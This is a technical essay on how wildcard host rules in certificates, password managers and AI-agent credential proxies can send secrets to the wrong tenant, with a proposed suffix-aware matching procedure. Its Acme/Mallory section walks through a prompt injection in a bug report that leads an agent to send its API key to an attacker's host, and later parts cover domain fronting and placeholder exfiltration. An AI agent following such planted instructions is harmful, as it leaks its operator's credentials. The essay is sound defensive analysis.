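A certificate authority checks who controls a name and then issues a certificate for it. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate authorities and software makers, writes the rules for this. Its check on wildcards under a public suffix dates from the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 96* (2013). Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, a certificate authority must do the following before it issues a wildcard certificate:

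1. It determines whether the domain after the asterisk is a public suffix or otherwise "registry-controlled".
2. If so, it refuses, unless the applicant proves rightful control of the entire namespace, meaning every name under that domain.

For the first step, the Forum recommends using only the ICANN section of a fresh copy of the public suffix list. A certificate authority that follows this advice refuses *.co.uk because co.uk is in that section. It treats *.github.io like *.example.com because github.io is not in that section.

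This makes sense for certificates. The businesses under co.uk run their own servers, and a certificate for *.co.uk would let its holder pose as any of them. GitHub, by contrast, runs the servers for every site under github.io, and its tenants supply only the pages. It can already answer as alice.github.io, so a wildcard certificate gives it no new power.

The two sections only approximate this distinction, because the private section also includes registry-like domains such as CentralNic's eu.com. Conversely, one company may run an entire top-level domain, as Google does with .google. The exception for applicants who control the whole namespace covers Google's case, but the rules don't define how to prove that control.

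*Final Minutes of the 2025-08-07 CA/B Forum Validation Subcommittee Teleconference* (Bonnell, 2025) records a discussion of this gap. One participant asked whether the rule would let Verisign, the registry for com, get a certificate for *.com. Ben Wilson of Mozilla thought the wording might allow it. The group also recalled its earlier decision not to make the public suffix list mandatory, which Ryan Sleevi, one of the list's maintainers, had supported. The group did not settle the scope of the exception or the proof required, and a draft that the CA/Browser Forum (2026) released for review in September kept the old wording.

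### How browsers check the certificate again

A browser can also refuse a wildcard that a certificate authority should not have issued. Until 2013, Chromium did this by requiring at least two labels after the asterisk. This blocked *.com but allowed *.co.uk, as the embedded-dot rule did for cookies.

Chromium's *Disallow wildcards from matching top-level registry controlled domains during cert validation* replaced the count with the public suffix list. Chromium (2013) was reviewing the change in May of that year, three months after the Forum's ballot. The new code looks up the host's suffix in the ICANN section and refuses the wildcard if the domain after the asterisk is that suffix:

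| Name in the certificate | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| *.com | Refused | Refused |
| *.co.uk | Accepted | Refused |
| *.com.br | Accepted | Refused |
| *.appspot.com | Accepted | Accepted |
| *.s3.amazonaws.com | Accepted | Accepted |

The developers deliberately left out the private section so that sites such as www.appspot.com would keep working. A later edit to the same code, also by Chromium, still excludes it. The code also refuses a wildcard directly under a top-level domain that the list does not contain. (The test for this misspells its example as *.exmaple, which could not match the host test.example anyway, so the test would pass even if the check were missing.)

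Firefox kept counting the labels in wildcard names. A Mozilla developer explained that its certificate code requires three, which is why it rejected *.dev8-namespace on what was probably a private network. The same kind of count kept Firefox users from reaching sites where Google used a certificate for *.google. According to a Mozilla bug report, they regained access only after Google withdrew the certificate.

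The browsers can therefore treat the same certificate differently. *The Case of the Montenegro Certificate* describes a certificate for *.gov.me that Chrome rejects because gov.me is on the list and Firefox accepts because the name has enough labels. A certificate authority could have issued it properly if Montenegro's government proved that it controls every name under gov.me. Chrome can't take that proof into account because it has only the certificate and the list.

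Mozilla's developers disagreed about whether a browser should make this check. In another Mozilla bug report, Markham argued that the software should not reject certificates from an authority it trusts merely because of a label count or the public suffix list. The person who filed the report replied that even a properly approved certificate for *.com would let the holder of its key pose as any site under com.

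### Controlling a namespace and answering at a name

Certificate authorities have had to distinguish control of a single host from control of every name beneath it, which a host rule can easily confuse. An applicant for api.example.com can prove control by putting a random value from the authority in a file on that host or in a DNS record. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC45* (2021) points out that the file demonstrates control only "over a particular host and service". Since December 2021, authorities may not accept the file as proof for a wildcard certificate. They may accept a DNS record, because someone who controls a domain's DNS can decide where every name beneath it points.

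Someone who has taken over shop.example.com can therefore pass the file check and get a valid certificate for that host, but not for *.example.com. If a proxy has the rule *.example.com, the certificate for that one host is enough to receive the key.

Aliases also separate the two kinds of control. Suppose a company makes example.com an alias for a content delivery network's name, so that the network answers requests for example.com. Under one reading of the CA/Browser Forum's earlier rules, the network might have used the alias to get a certificate for blog.example.com as well. The Forum's *Ballot SC0101v2* (2026) closes this gap, because the alias gives the network no control over other names under example.com. Certificate authorities could keep using the earlier rules until 15 November 2026. The network still answers requests for example.com, so an operator who allows that host trusts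 the network with the key.

A certificate may not even identify the party that answers a request. In *EV Wildcards* (2015), a discussion on the Forum's mailing list, a participant noted that Google could get separate certificates for foo.appspot.com, bar.appspot.com and mywebshop.appspot.com, all with Google's details. Those details would be correct, since Google owns appspot.com, but they wouldn't show users which customer's program would receive their data.

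Chromium's certificate check would be the wrong one to copy into a credential proxy. It accepts *.appspot.com because Google controls the whole namespace, but a host rule with that wildcard could send an API key to any customer whose program runs under appspot.com. To catch this, a proxy would need the private section of the public suffix list, which includes appspot.com and which the certificate check leaves out.

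Certificates also expire, unlike most host rules. Since March 2026, a new certificate may last at most 200 days, and an authority may reuse a domain check for up to 200 days. In March 2029, the Forum will shorten these limits to 47 days for certificates and 10 days for domain checks. An authority will therefore notice fairly soon if a domain has changed owners, but it won't notice a new tenant, because the owner stays the same.

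### Matching by registrable domain and by exact host

A password manager stores each login with the address where the user saved it. When the user opens another login page, the manager compares that page's address with the stored one to see if they match. Bitwarden lets the user choose the matching rule. The default, "Base domain", compares registrable domains, while "Host" compares the full host name and the port, if there is one.

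The table takes a login for https://sub.domain.com:4000, an example from Bitwarden's help page, and compares the two modes:

| Page the user opens | Base domain | Host |
|---|---|---|
| https://sub.domain.com:4000/page.html | Match | Match |
| https://sub.domain.com:5000 | Match | No match |
| https://sub2.sub.domain.com:4000 | Match | No match |
| https://domain.com | Match | No match |

The looser mode is convenient because companies often use one login on several hosts. The user doesn't have to store the same password for both www.example.com and account.example.com, and the mode keeps working if the company moves its login page. But it relies on one party controlling the registrable domain and on the manager identifying that domain correctly.

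Indian banks recently broke that assumption by moving to names under bank.in. In *Do recognize BANK.IN and other Indian zones as TLD*, a thread on Bitwarden's forum, a user asked Bitwarden to treat bank.in as a suffix. Someone explained in reply that Bitwarden was treating bank.in as the base domain, so a login for one bank would match all the others. They suggested switching to Host matching, either for each bank or as the default, but warned that some of the user's other logins might then stop matching.

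When a user fills in a password from the suggestions above the iPhone keyboard, iOS always matches by base domain, whatever match mode the user has chosen in Bitwarden.

Bitwarden's third mode, "Starts with", accepts any page whose address begins with the stored text. If the user stores https://example.com without a closing slash, the mode also accepts https://example.com.attacker.net, much as a check for domains ending in example.com also accepts badexample.com.

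Chromium's password manager also matches by registrable domain, but it treats these matches more cautiously than exact ones. Ghacks' *Google Chrome's password autofill to receive new feature* describes the original version, which users had to switch on. If Chrome had saved a login for www.facebook.com, it suggested that login on another Facebook subdomain only after the user typed the first letter of the username, and it showed the domain where the login was saved.

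This method keeps tenants on a shared suffix separate if the password manager's list contains the suffix and the manager uses the list's private section, as Chromium presumably does here. Otherwise, Chromium could suggest a password that a visitor saved on Alice's site when they visit Bob's, although it would not fill in the password until the visitor accepted.

When a user accepts a suffix-matched login on a new host, Chromium automatically saves it for that host, according to vabr in *PSL matched credentials with user-overwritten password are no longer PSL matched*. The host then has an exact match, so the user's approval extends beyond that visit. If the user accepts the suggestion but types a different password, Chromium asks before saving the new password.

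### When one click is enough to expose a password

In August 2025 the security researcher Marek Tóth demonstrated how little a required click may protect. As The Hacker News (2025) reported, a single click anywhere on an attacker's page could release card details, passwords and other stored data from popular password managers. The attack takes advantage of managers that draw their menus inside the web page, where the page's own scripts can change how the menus look:

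1. The attacker's script makes the manager's menu invisible.
2. It puts something harmless in the same place for the user to click.
3. The user's click reaches the hidden menu, and the manager fills in the form.
4. The script reads what the manager has filled in.

An unrelated site can't get the password for example.com this way, because the manager won't offer it there. But a manager that matches by registrable domain also offers the password on subdomains, where anyone who can run a script could try to steal it. *DEF CON Researcher Exposes How Password Managers Betray Your Trust*, a sharply worded blog post about the finding, says that all password managers fill in logins on every subdomain. An attacker who hijacks a subdomain, or exploits a flaw in a legitimate one, could therefore steal the main site's password with one click.

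"All" is probably too strong for shared domains. In *How to do TLD matching for Firebase apps instead of FQDN matching*, kylemcnallycr complained that 1Password would not offer logins across different firebaseapp.com sites. The company replied that this was deliberate and that it keeps a list of domains, such as wordpress.com, whose subdomains count as separate logins. This separation protects one WordPress customer's visitors from another customer, but it doesn't help a company whose own subdomain an attacker has hijacked.

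Passwords are also easier to steal than API keys on hosting services where tenants can run scripts but can't read headers, because a script can read a password from a form on the page.

CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, concluded that no single party could eliminate the clickjacking problem. It advised users to install updates and consider limiting or disabling autofill. In *URI matching preference order*, another thread on Bitwarden's forum, a user recommended Host as the default. With that setting, the manager would not fill a password for goodguy.googlesites.com on badguy.googlesites.com, even if an attacker had tricked the user into clicking.

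### A proxy has nobody to ask

A person filling in a password can see the page and usually knows why they opened it, so they can decline if Chrome offers a login from www.example.com on an unfamiliar subdomain. This safeguard is weak because few people know who controls a given subdomain, and Tóth's attack can hide the choice. But it doesn't depend on the public suffix list, so it can sometimes catch a mistake caused by a missing entry.

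The operator of a credential proxy makes the corresponding decision when writing the host rule. At that point, mallory.example.com may not exist yet. If the agent calls it six months later, the proxy sends the key without showing anyone the name. The agent cannot be relied on to check the name, since a hostile web page may be directing it. The proxy could ask the operator to approve each request, but then the agent could not work unattended, and an operator who sees hundreds of prompts will probably stop reading them.

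The IETF's certificate standard is stricter for programs that run unattended. If a certificate doesn't match, a program under a user's direct control may let an advanced user continue. An automated program should end the connection and log the error, and its developers must leave this behaviour on by default. A proxy can also end the connection and log an error when a host is unlisted, but a wildcard that is too broad produces a match, so the operator gets no error to investigate.

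## Wildcard host rules in agent credential proxies, 2025 to 2026

Credential proxies do little to help operators spot a bad wildcard when writing a rule. Two of the seven compared here refuse *.com, but all seven appear to accept *.co.uk and *.github.io.

### Permitting traffic and releasing a secret

An operator often writes one set of host rules for the hosts an agent may contact and another for the hosts that may receive a key. Both sets can contain patterns such as *.example.com, but a pattern that is reasonable in the first may be dangerous in the second.

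Suppose an operator uses a wildcard host pattern to let an agent read every site run by a hosting company's customers. A hostile customer could mislead the agent and perhaps get it to send private files. If the operator uses the same pattern in a credential rule, that customer's server may also receive the key.

In Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, the manual for a service that runs agents' code in isolation, a list of domains controls access, and separate rules under each domain control whether the firewall adds a credential. In E2B's *Internet access*, the manual for a similar service, an operator who has E2B add a header to a host's requests must still allow traffic to that host separately. fnox has credential rules and a second list, `allow_domains`, for hosts that the agent may reach without a key. The example list includes `*.githubusercontent.com`. Sending a GitHub token to all those hosts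 would be a poor choice if the agent only needs to download public files.

Coder's *Rules Engine* describes rules for agents that run in a company's development environments. These rules only permit traffic, so they can't leak a key by themselves, and Coder is therefore not among the seven.

The two decisions are easy to merge by accident. In OpenShell, NVIDIA's tool for running agents under file and network restrictions, a provider profile describes a credential and the endpoints it is for. *Providers v2* says NVIDIA plans to use these endpoints to limit which requests can receive the credential. When it was written, they affected only the traffic policy, so an agent could presumably use a credential at any host it was allowed to reach. *Manage Providers* describes a tighter arrangement for fixed credentials. The profile normally names at least one endpoint, and if it names none, the operator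 has to attach the credential to an endpoint explicitly.

### How far a wildcard reaches

The seven proxies include a small open-source one, whose matching code is in shuru_proxy's *config.rs*. Infisical, which makes a secrets manager, documents another in *Proxied services*. The company has since deprecated this proxy in favour of Agent Vault, but existing setups still work. The remaining two are Varlock, a tool for managing environment variables, and OpenShell. Varlock's *Proxy routing rules* describes the first, and NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* describes the second.

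| Proxy | Labels that `*.` can stand for | Matches the bare domain? | Check on the wildcard base | Hosts with no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fnox | One | No | At least two labels | Refused by default |
| Docker (custom secrets) | One; `**.` for any number | Not stated | None documented | Separate network policy applies |
| shuru_proxy | Any number | No | None in the matching code | Allowed if the traffic list is empty |
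| Vercel | Any number | No | None documented | Allowed by default; refused once the operator lists domains |
| Infisical | One | No | None documented | Forwarded without a key by default |
| Varlock | Not stated | Not stated | None documented | Forwarded without a key by default |
| NVIDIA's OpenShell | One; `**.` for any number (inferred) | No | Not a top-level domain | Refused |

None of these programs documents a check against the public suffix list. Some may still perform one, since only shuru_proxy's entry comes from source code and the rest come from manuals.

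For a pattern that starts with an asterisk and a dot, such as *.example.com, the matching function in shuru_proxy removes those two characters and keeps example.com. It then accepts any host whose name ends with example.com, is longer than example.com, and has a dot just before that ending. The dot requirement excludes notexample.com, as the equivalent condition does for cookies. The function has six tests, none of which uses a public suffix.

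The same function compares hosts for both secrets and traffic, but an empty list has opposite effects. The agent may contact any domain if the traffic list is empty, whereas the proxy never sends a secret that has no hosts listed. The difference is sensible because an operator who forgets to list a secret's hosts finds out when a request fails.

The number of labels a wildcard can match matters most when a company lets other people use names under its own domain. Suppose the owner of example.com runs its API at api.example.com and rents out names under apps.example.com. In fnox or Infisical, *.example.com covers api.example.com but not alice.apps.example.com, because Alice's name is two labels below example.com. In shuru_proxy or Vercel, the same rule covers both, so Alice can receive the key meant for the API. A one-label limit doesn't help if the owner rents out names directly under example.com.

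Docker uses one asterisk for the narrow meaning and two for the wide one, so the operator can choose. A wildcard rule copied unchanged from Infisical to Vercel matches more hosts.

Vercel also allows an asterisk in the middle of a pattern. Its manual gives the example www.\*.com, which matches www.example.com, but also www.mallory.com and the www host of every other name registered under com. Coder's table of examples for its traffic rules includes similar patterns, such as \*.\*.com. A check that only looks at what follows a leading asterisk would miss www.\*.com.

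OpenShell allows the asterisk only in the first label, where it can stand for part of the label, as in NVIDIA's example *-aiplatform.googleapis.com. Strangers can't choose names directly under googleapis.com, so this pattern is fairly safe. A pattern like *-acme.service.example is riskier on a hosting service where customers choose their own names, because an attacker can register mallory-acme.service.example, which matches it.

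### Two labels are not enough

These are the results for four patterns. "Inferred" means that the documentation states no rule against the pattern but doesn't mention it either.

| Proxy | *.com | *.co.uk | *.github.io | *.example.com |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fnox | Refuses | Accepts (inferred) | Accepts (inferred) | Accepts |
| Docker (custom secrets) | Accepts (inferred) | Accepts (inferred) | Accepts (inferred) | Accepts |
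| shuru_proxy | Accepts (from code) | Accepts (from code) | Accepts (from code) | Accepts |
| Vercel | Accepts (inferred) | Accepts (inferred) | Accepts (inferred) | Accepts |
| Infisical | Accepts (inferred) | Accepts (inferred) | Accepts (inferred) | Accepts |
| Varlock | Accepts (inferred) | Accepts (inferred) | Accepts (inferred) | Accepts |
| NVIDIA's OpenShell | Refuses | Accepts (inferred) | Accepts (inferred) | Accepts |

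fnox requires at least two labels after the asterisk. That rules out com but not co.uk, which has two. The cookie standard of 1997 made the same mistake with its embedded-dot test, and so did Chromium's certificate check until 2013. For co.uk, fnox's documented rule is weaker than the one Netscape wrote down in 1994, which asked for an extra dot.

According to an early description of its validation rules, NVIDIA's OpenShell accepted a pattern such as *.com ("only two labels") but warned that it covered a whole top-level domain. OpenShell now rejects it when the policy loads. It presumably still accepts *.co.uk, since co.uk isn't a top-level domain.

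Under fnox's one-label limit, *.co.uk would match example.co.uk but not api.example.co.uk, so the rule would not cover most businesses' API hosts. The limit still gives little protection, because an attacker can register a new name directly under co.uk and run a server on that exact name, which the rule would match.

Few operators would type *.co.uk on purpose, but a script might produce it. A script that builds wildcards from the last two labels of a known host turns api.example.com into *.example.com, which is probably what the operator wanted, but it also turns api.example.co.uk into *.co.uk. A language model asked to write the proxy's configuration could make the same error. fnox can print its active rules without loading any secrets, which gives the operator a chance to notice a bad rule.

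The github.io pattern is a more likely mistake because the domain looks like GitHub's, and GitHub does own it. The damage there would probably be small, since GitHub's tenants can't read request headers. The same kind of pattern is much worse on a service whose tenants run their own servers, and an operator can't tell which kind of service it is by counting the labels in the domain name.

### One tenant receives another tenant's key

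The attack works even if the proxy has no flaw. Suppose a company called Acme rents databases from a hosting service that gives every customer hosts of the form name.service.example and lets customers run their own code there. Acme has acme-eu.service.example and acme-us.service.example and expects to add more, so its operator writes a credential rule for *.service.example.

1. Mallory opens an account with the service and obtains mallory.service.example. She sets up a program there that records the headers of incoming requests.
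2. She posts an instruction where Acme's agent is likely to read it, perhaps in a bug report. It tells the agent to send its results to mallory.service.example.
3. The agent follows the instruction and makes the request through the proxy.
4. The proxy checks the certificate, which is genuine. It compares the host with the rule, finds a match, and puts Acme's key in the Authorization header.
5. Mallory copies the key and uses it from her own computer to read Acme's databases.

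Most of the usual protections don't apply. Strict mode blocks hosts that have no rule, but this host has one. Limiting the key to certain methods and paths doesn't stop Mallory either, because her server can answer at the same paths as Acme's, and she can usually find those paths in the service's public documentation.

The attack depends on how the service handles a request before it reaches the tenant. If the service checks the key at a shared entrance and removes it, Mallory's program never sees the key. The service might also issue keys that work only from Acme's network addresses. An operator can sometimes find out from the service's documentation whether it takes either precaution, but neither is part of the host rule.

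Acme may be able to discover the theft afterwards from fnox's log, which records the method, domain and path of each request and the name of the secret fnox added. fnox would log the request as an ordinary success, so someone would have to read the log and notice that Acme's key went to an unfamiliar domain, mallory.service.example.

The agent might also end up with the real key. Varlock removes echoed keys only from small, uncompressed text, so Mallory's server could compress the key and return it. The server could also return an encoded copy, which Varlock wouldn't recognise. Varlock therefore advises operators to give a secret only to hosts they trust not to return it.

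### Placeholders and automatic headers

Docker's built-in services, Vercel's firewall and Infisical's "header rewrites" add the key to any matching request. LangChain's proxy for its agent platform does the same, according to *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* (Loganathan, 2026). So does the proxy described in *Credential Bindings* by Lens, which makes tools for managing servers.

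Other proxies add the key only where the agent has put a placeholder. fnox, shuru_proxy, Varlock and OpenShell do this, as do Docker's custom secrets and Infisical's "secret substitution".

With automatic headers, any request to Mallory's host releases the key, even one for an image or a software package. A redirect to that host also releases it. Many HTTP clients drop the Authorization header when a redirect leads to a different host, so that a key meant for the first host doesn't reach the second, but a proxy that adds headers automatically sits after the client and puts the key back. With a placeholder, the client drops the placeholder along with the header, so the proxy has nothing to replace.

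A placeholder does less to stop Mallory if she can change the agent's software settings. Many client libraries let the user choose the API's base address. She can ask the agent to set it to mallory.service.example, and the library will put the placeholder in the right header on every call, so the agent doesn't have to know what the placeholder is for.

Placeholders can also expose a key when the host rule is exact and the operator chose the right host. Varlock gives the example of an email API. A hostile instruction tells the agent to send an email with the placeholder in its text. If the proxy replaces placeholders anywhere in a request, it writes the real key into the email, and the email service delivers it to the attacker.

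By default, Varlock replaces placeholders only in headers. It skips headers such as User-Agent, which servers often log. To replace a placeholder in a request body, the operator normally has to name the field. Infisical lets the operator choose among the path, query, headers and body. NVIDIA's OpenShell can replace placeholders in request bodies of up to 256 KiB, but that setting is off by default.

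A proxy that uses placeholders can also detect some attacks. sproxy, another open-source proxy, blocks and records requests that carry a secret's placeholder to a host outside that secret's list. A proxy that adds headers automatically cannot make this check, because the requests contain no placeholder. In Acme's case, the check would not detect the attack, because the wildcard puts Mallory's host on the list.

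Another design relies less on the host rule. In agentsh's *Policy Reference*, the operator ties each secret to one full upstream address, such as https://api.github.com. The agent calls a local address like /svc/github/, and the proxy sends the request to the fixed upstream. The agent doesn't name the host, so it can't name a different tenant. However, the operator needs one entry for each host, and the client software has to accept an unusual base address.

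The other design keeps the key out of the request. Some APIs expect a signature that the client computes from the request and a secret key. Varlock can compute the signature in the proxy, so a wrong host receives the signature but not the key. Mallory can't recover the key from the signature, but she may be able to forward the signed request to the real API. Varlock's example signs the time, method, path and body but not the host name, so the signature doesn't show which host the agent meant. Replaying one request before its timestamp expires is still much less useful than having the key.

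### Why operators want wildcards

An operator may have good reasons to write a wildcard, and several manuals include one among their examples:

- Google runs its AI platform on a separate host for each region, such as us-central1-aiplatform.googleapis.com. NVIDIA's pattern *-aiplatform.googleapis.com covers them all.
- Amazon's cloud has a great many services in many regions. Varlock's example uses *.amazonaws.com, so that one rule covers whichever ones the client calls.
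- Storage services often put the name of a storage area, called a bucket, in the host name. fnox's *.s3.example.com covers bucket.s3.example.com and any bucket that someone creates later.

Without the wildcard, the operator has to know every host in advance. If they miss one, fnox refuses the request, while a more permissive proxy sends it without its key. The troubleshooting guide in Infisical's *Local Agent Proxy* says the agent may then receive a 401 error, which means the API rejected the request as unauthenticated, and suggests comparing the host pattern with the exact hostname. An operator whose agent failed overnight for this reason may well widen the pattern, and nothing comparable pushes them to narrow it.

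Varlock's example rule for *.amazonaws.com is less risky than it looks. Such a rule would normally be a bad one because Amazon's customers also have names under amazonaws.com. But Varlock signs these requests instead of sending the secret itself, and the example also restricts the rule to two Amazon services.

For well-known APIs, an exact list of hosts is often practical. Docker's built-in settings cover 11 services with 31 exact hosts and no wildcards. Four of the services need only one host. GitHub is the most complicated, with six: github.com, api.github.com, gist.github.com, copilot.github.com, raw.githubusercontent.com and api.githubcopilot.com.

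Vercel's example for GitHub instead attaches a token to *.github.com. This covers three of Docker's six hosts but misses the others, including the bare domain github.com, which the wildcard doesn't match. It also covers every other subdomain of github.com at any depth, including npm.pkg.github.com, which serves software packages. Docker leaves that host out of its GitHub settings and asks users who need it to set up a separate secret. GitHub controls the names under github.com, so the extra hosts are probably harmless today, but they would become harmful if someone hijacked one of the subdomains or if GitHub started giving names to customers there again.

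Docker's list has the opposite weakness. For Google's AI platform, it contains aiplatform.googleapis.com but none of the regional hosts, so an agent that needs a particular region would need an extra rule. The operator can repeat the `--host` option to give one custom secret several exact hosts, which Docker suggests for an API split across related names. This is more work than a wildcard, but the operator sees each name before the proxy can use it.

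fnox isn't the only tool whose makers warn about broad rules. Loganathan recommends allowing the GitHub paths an agent needs "but not arbitrary GitHub-adjacent domains". E2B warns that allowing one hostname on shared infrastructure can open a way to others on the same endpoint, and Vercel prefers narrow hostnames whose servers don't also host other sites. These warnings leave the operator to find out who shares a domain. The public suffix list could answer part of that question automatically.

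### An exact host name can still reach another tenant

A browser builds its own requests, so when it sends a cookie to api.example.com, it also names api.example.com as the host it wants. An agent's client software may be under an attacker's influence, and it can name two different hosts in one request. The first name appears unencrypted at the start of the connection, in the Server Name Indication (SNI) field. The second is in the HTTP Host header, which is encrypted. Large hosting services often use the SNI name to choose a certificate and the Host header to choose the customer.

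Vercel's firewall matches domains by the SNI name. Suppose Acme's operator replaces the wildcard with an exact rule for acme-eu.service.example. The agent could open a connection under that name and put mallory.service.example in the Host header, a technique known as domain fronting. If the service accepts the mismatch, it routes the request to Mallory. Vercel notes that many providers reject such requests, but its firewall doesn't prevent the mismatch by default.

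A credential rule can close this gap because the firewall has to decrypt the request to add the key. Vercel shows how to make the rule also overwrite the Host header with the permitted name. If the operator doesn't do that, the client's Host header presumably stays in place. Other proxies that decrypt requests could compare the two names and refuse the request if they differ.

A credential proxy that uses cookie rules to match hostnames also needs to confirm that the hostname it matched is the one the server will use. Cookies never needed this check because the browser is trusted to act for the user.

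### Whether a host can replace a stored credential

An attack similar to cookie tossing could work on a proxy that stores tokens from responses, though it couldn't replace a fixed API key. Suppose such a proxy accepted new OAuth tokens from any host matching *.service.example. Mallory's server could reply with a token for her own account. The proxy would store it, and the agent would keep working, but in Mallory's account, where she could read whatever it uploaded. Ward did something similar to Gitpod's users with a tossed session cookie.

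The documentation for these proxies doesn't describe any design that permits this. Docker refreshes OAuth tokens on the operator's machine, and the operator approves a list of domains that includes the host that issues tokens. Docker distinguishes that host from the "resource hosts", which only receive the token. If the proxy accepts new tokens only from the issuing host, as this separation suggests, a tenant on another host can't supply one. A malicious third-party kit could still name a bad issuing host, and the operator would have to notice it in the approval prompt.

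Docker also has a setting that passes the real token response into the agent's environment, for kits that need it. This removes the proxy's main benefit for that credential, regardless of the host rule.

Loganathan describes a proxy that stores credentials it gets from the operator's own server. When a request matches and the proxy has no credential ready, it sends the destination's host and port to that server, which returns the headers to add. A host on the internet can't write to the proxy's credential store. The operator's server could also apply a stricter check, such as refusing to return a key for mallory.service.example.

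The proxy caches the returned headers for a set time so that it doesn't have to repeat the check for every request. It needs to cache them separately for each exact host. If it kept one copy for a whole wildcard, a request to acme-eu.service.example would fill the cache, and a request to Mallory's host a minute later would use the same key without a new check. Any proxy that caches approvals also needs to store them separately for each host.

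Stored credentials that expire quickly also limit the damage from a wrong match, because Mallory has less time to use any she receives. Lens uses 60-second tokens for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and temporary session credentials for Amazon's cloud. Infisical's proxy can obtain short-lived credentials as it needs them and renew them before they expire. However, Mallory can ask the agent to call her again, and the proxy will send her a new credential as long as the host rule matches.

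### Published flaws and what they leave out

No public report up to autumn 2026 appears to describe a credential proxy that leaked a key to another tenant through a wildcard. The closest case is in n8n, a workflow tool also used to build AI agents. It lets users limit a stored credential to certain domains. Corgea's *n8n's domain allowlist bypass enables credential exfiltration* describes a flaw in that limit, CVE-2026-25631, through which a logged-in attacker could send requests with credentials to unintended domains.

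Only credentials with wildcard patterns such as *.example.com were at risk. n8n fixed the flaw in version 1.121.0 and told users who couldn't upgrade to list their domains explicitly. The advisory is good evidence that people attach credentials to wildcards and that exact names can replace them, at least temporarily. But the fault was in n8n's check, and the advisory doesn't show that a shared domain caused a leak.

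Other advisories concern credentials or trusted hosts without involving the ownership of subdomains:

- Corgea's *n8n* covers a second n8n flaw, rated critical, in which one of the program's own endpoints bypassed the domain limit altogether. n8n fixed it in version 2.20.0.
- GCVE's *GHSA-4FG7-F244-3J49* (2026) describes a set of web services called HAX open-apis, which sent login details to any address that contained an approved host name somewhere in its text.
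- Corgea's *OpenClaw* describes an AI agent program that could accept a host because its name began like a trusted one.
- CIRCL's *GHSA-V54H-CP2W-9X4G* (2026) describes a command-line tool from Coder that replaced a placeholder in a web address with the user's real session token without checking where the address led.

The HAX and OpenClaw flaws are errors in comparing names. A program can avoid them by comparing whole labels from the right, as shuru_proxy does. The Coder flaw is simpler because the tool had a placeholder but no host rule.

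The lack of an advisory about tenants is weak evidence that the problem is rare. Security advisories describe unintended behavior in software. A proxy that sends Acme's key to mallory.service.example under the rule *.service.example is working as documented, so the vendor has no flaw to announce. Acme might revoke the key and correct its rule without telling anyone. Many of these proxies are also very new, and several of their features are still in testing, so a public case has had little time to appear.

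## A suffix-aware matching procedure for credential host rules

No credential proxy is known to check its wildcards against the public suffix list, though some network firewalls do. In *New use case*, Ahuja (2024) told the list's maintainers about one such firewall, made by his company, Chaser Systems. It refuses patterns such as `*.github.io` and `*.cloudflare.net`. Ahuja had long resisted adding wildcards because users wanted to allow everything with an asterisk and treat that as filtering.

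A credential proxy could make the same check when it loads a host rule. It also needs to check each request, because the list may contain suffixes beneath a base that looks acceptable. The procedure below makes both checks. It is based on what browsers and this firewall do, and nobody has tested it in a working proxy.

### Finding the zone of a name

Both checks depend on how far one party's control extends around a given name. This area, called the name's zone in the function below, is normally the registrable domain.

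```
zone(name, secret):
    suffix, source = look up name in the list and the tenant table
    if suffix has an override for this secret:  return suffix
    if source is the default rule:              return none
    if suffix equals name:                      return none
    return suffix plus the next label to its left
```

The lookup uses the public suffix list's usual algorithm with both the ICANN and private sections. The tenant table holds suffixes that the operator has added. An override records that one organisation controls everything under a suffix.

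The third line departs from the usual algorithm, which treats an unlisted ending as if it were com. For a credential, an unlisted ending more likely means an internal network or an old copy of the list, so the function returns nothing and leaves the decision to the operator. The proxy's library must be able to report when it used the default rule. A developer in a discussion of Go's suffix library says the library's interface already distinguishes the ICANN section, the private section and the default rule.

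The fourth line handles a host that is itself a public suffix. van Kesteren (2018) quotes Ryan Sleevi's example of appspot.com, which is a public suffix but also a domain registered under com. Sleevi recalled that some browser features treat it as a suffix and others as an ordinary domain. For a credential, the function must return "none", because if it returned appspot.com as its own zone, the proxy would accept *.appspot.com.

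### The load check

The operator writes a rule in Docker's notation, as an exact host, a pattern starting with `*.` to match one extra label, or a pattern starting with `**.` to match any number of them.

```
load(pattern, secret):
    if pattern starts with "**.":   depth = any, name = the rest
    else if it starts with "*.":    depth = 1,   name = the rest
    else:                           depth = 0,   name = pattern

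    name = normalise(name)
    if normalise failed:            refuse "invalid name"
    if depth is 0:                  store an exact rule and stop
    if name is an IP address:       refuse "wildcard on an address"
    if the list is missing:         refuse "no suffix list"
    if zone(name, secret) is none:  refuse "public suffix or unlisted ending"

    store name as the base, with depth, secret and list version
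```

The `normalise` step puts each name into one standard form, so that the proxy never compares two spellings of the same host. Following Bingler and colleagues, it converts every label to lower-case Punycode and fails if a label looks like Punycode but isn't valid. It removes one final dot, which is legitimate in a host name, but fails on two, as Chromium does. It also fails on percent signs, because some programs would read ex%61mple.com as example.com, and on any asterisk that remains.

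The last condition rules out patterns such as `www.*.com` and `*.s3.*.amazonaws.com`. Ahuja's firewall also rejects the Amazon pattern, but he had to write his own parser because most libraries expect a complete host name. If the proxy allows only a leading wildcard, it can remove the wildcard and look up the rest with an ordinary library.

Other wildcard symbols need the same treatment. Chaser Systems' *Wildcards and System 2 Thinking*, the firewall's manual, uses a question mark to stand for one character. One of its examples, ?????.???, matches any name made of five characters, a dot and three characters, such as scone.com or buddy.dog. The firewall's list check therefore presumably doesn't cover question marks.

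When the proxy refuses a rule, it should immediately report the refusal and the reason to the operator. According to a bug report, OpenShell 0.0.25 accepted a policy containing *.com without an error, then closed every matching connection and logged nothing, so the user had no way to tell from the program that the wildcard was the cause.

The proxy doesn't need the public suffix list to check an exact rule, so it can store one even if the list is missing. It should try exact rules before wildcards, in case the operator has given one host its own key. When someone enters a wildcard, the proxy can search its log for hosts the agent has already used under that base. If there are only a few, the operator may prefer to write an exact rule for each.

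### The request check

```
may_send(rule, requested_host):
    host = normalise(requested_host)
    if normalise failed:                   refuse "invalid name"
    if rule is exact:                      allow only if host equals rule.name
    if host is an IP address:              refuse "address"
    if the list is missing:                refuse "no suffix list"
    if host does not end with "." + base:  refuse "no match"

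    extra = labels in host - labels in base
    if depth is 1 and extra is not 1:      refuse "too deep"

    z = zone(host, rule.secret)
    if z is none:                          refuse "host is a suffix"
    if z differs from zone(base, rule.secret):

refuse "different owner"
    allow
```

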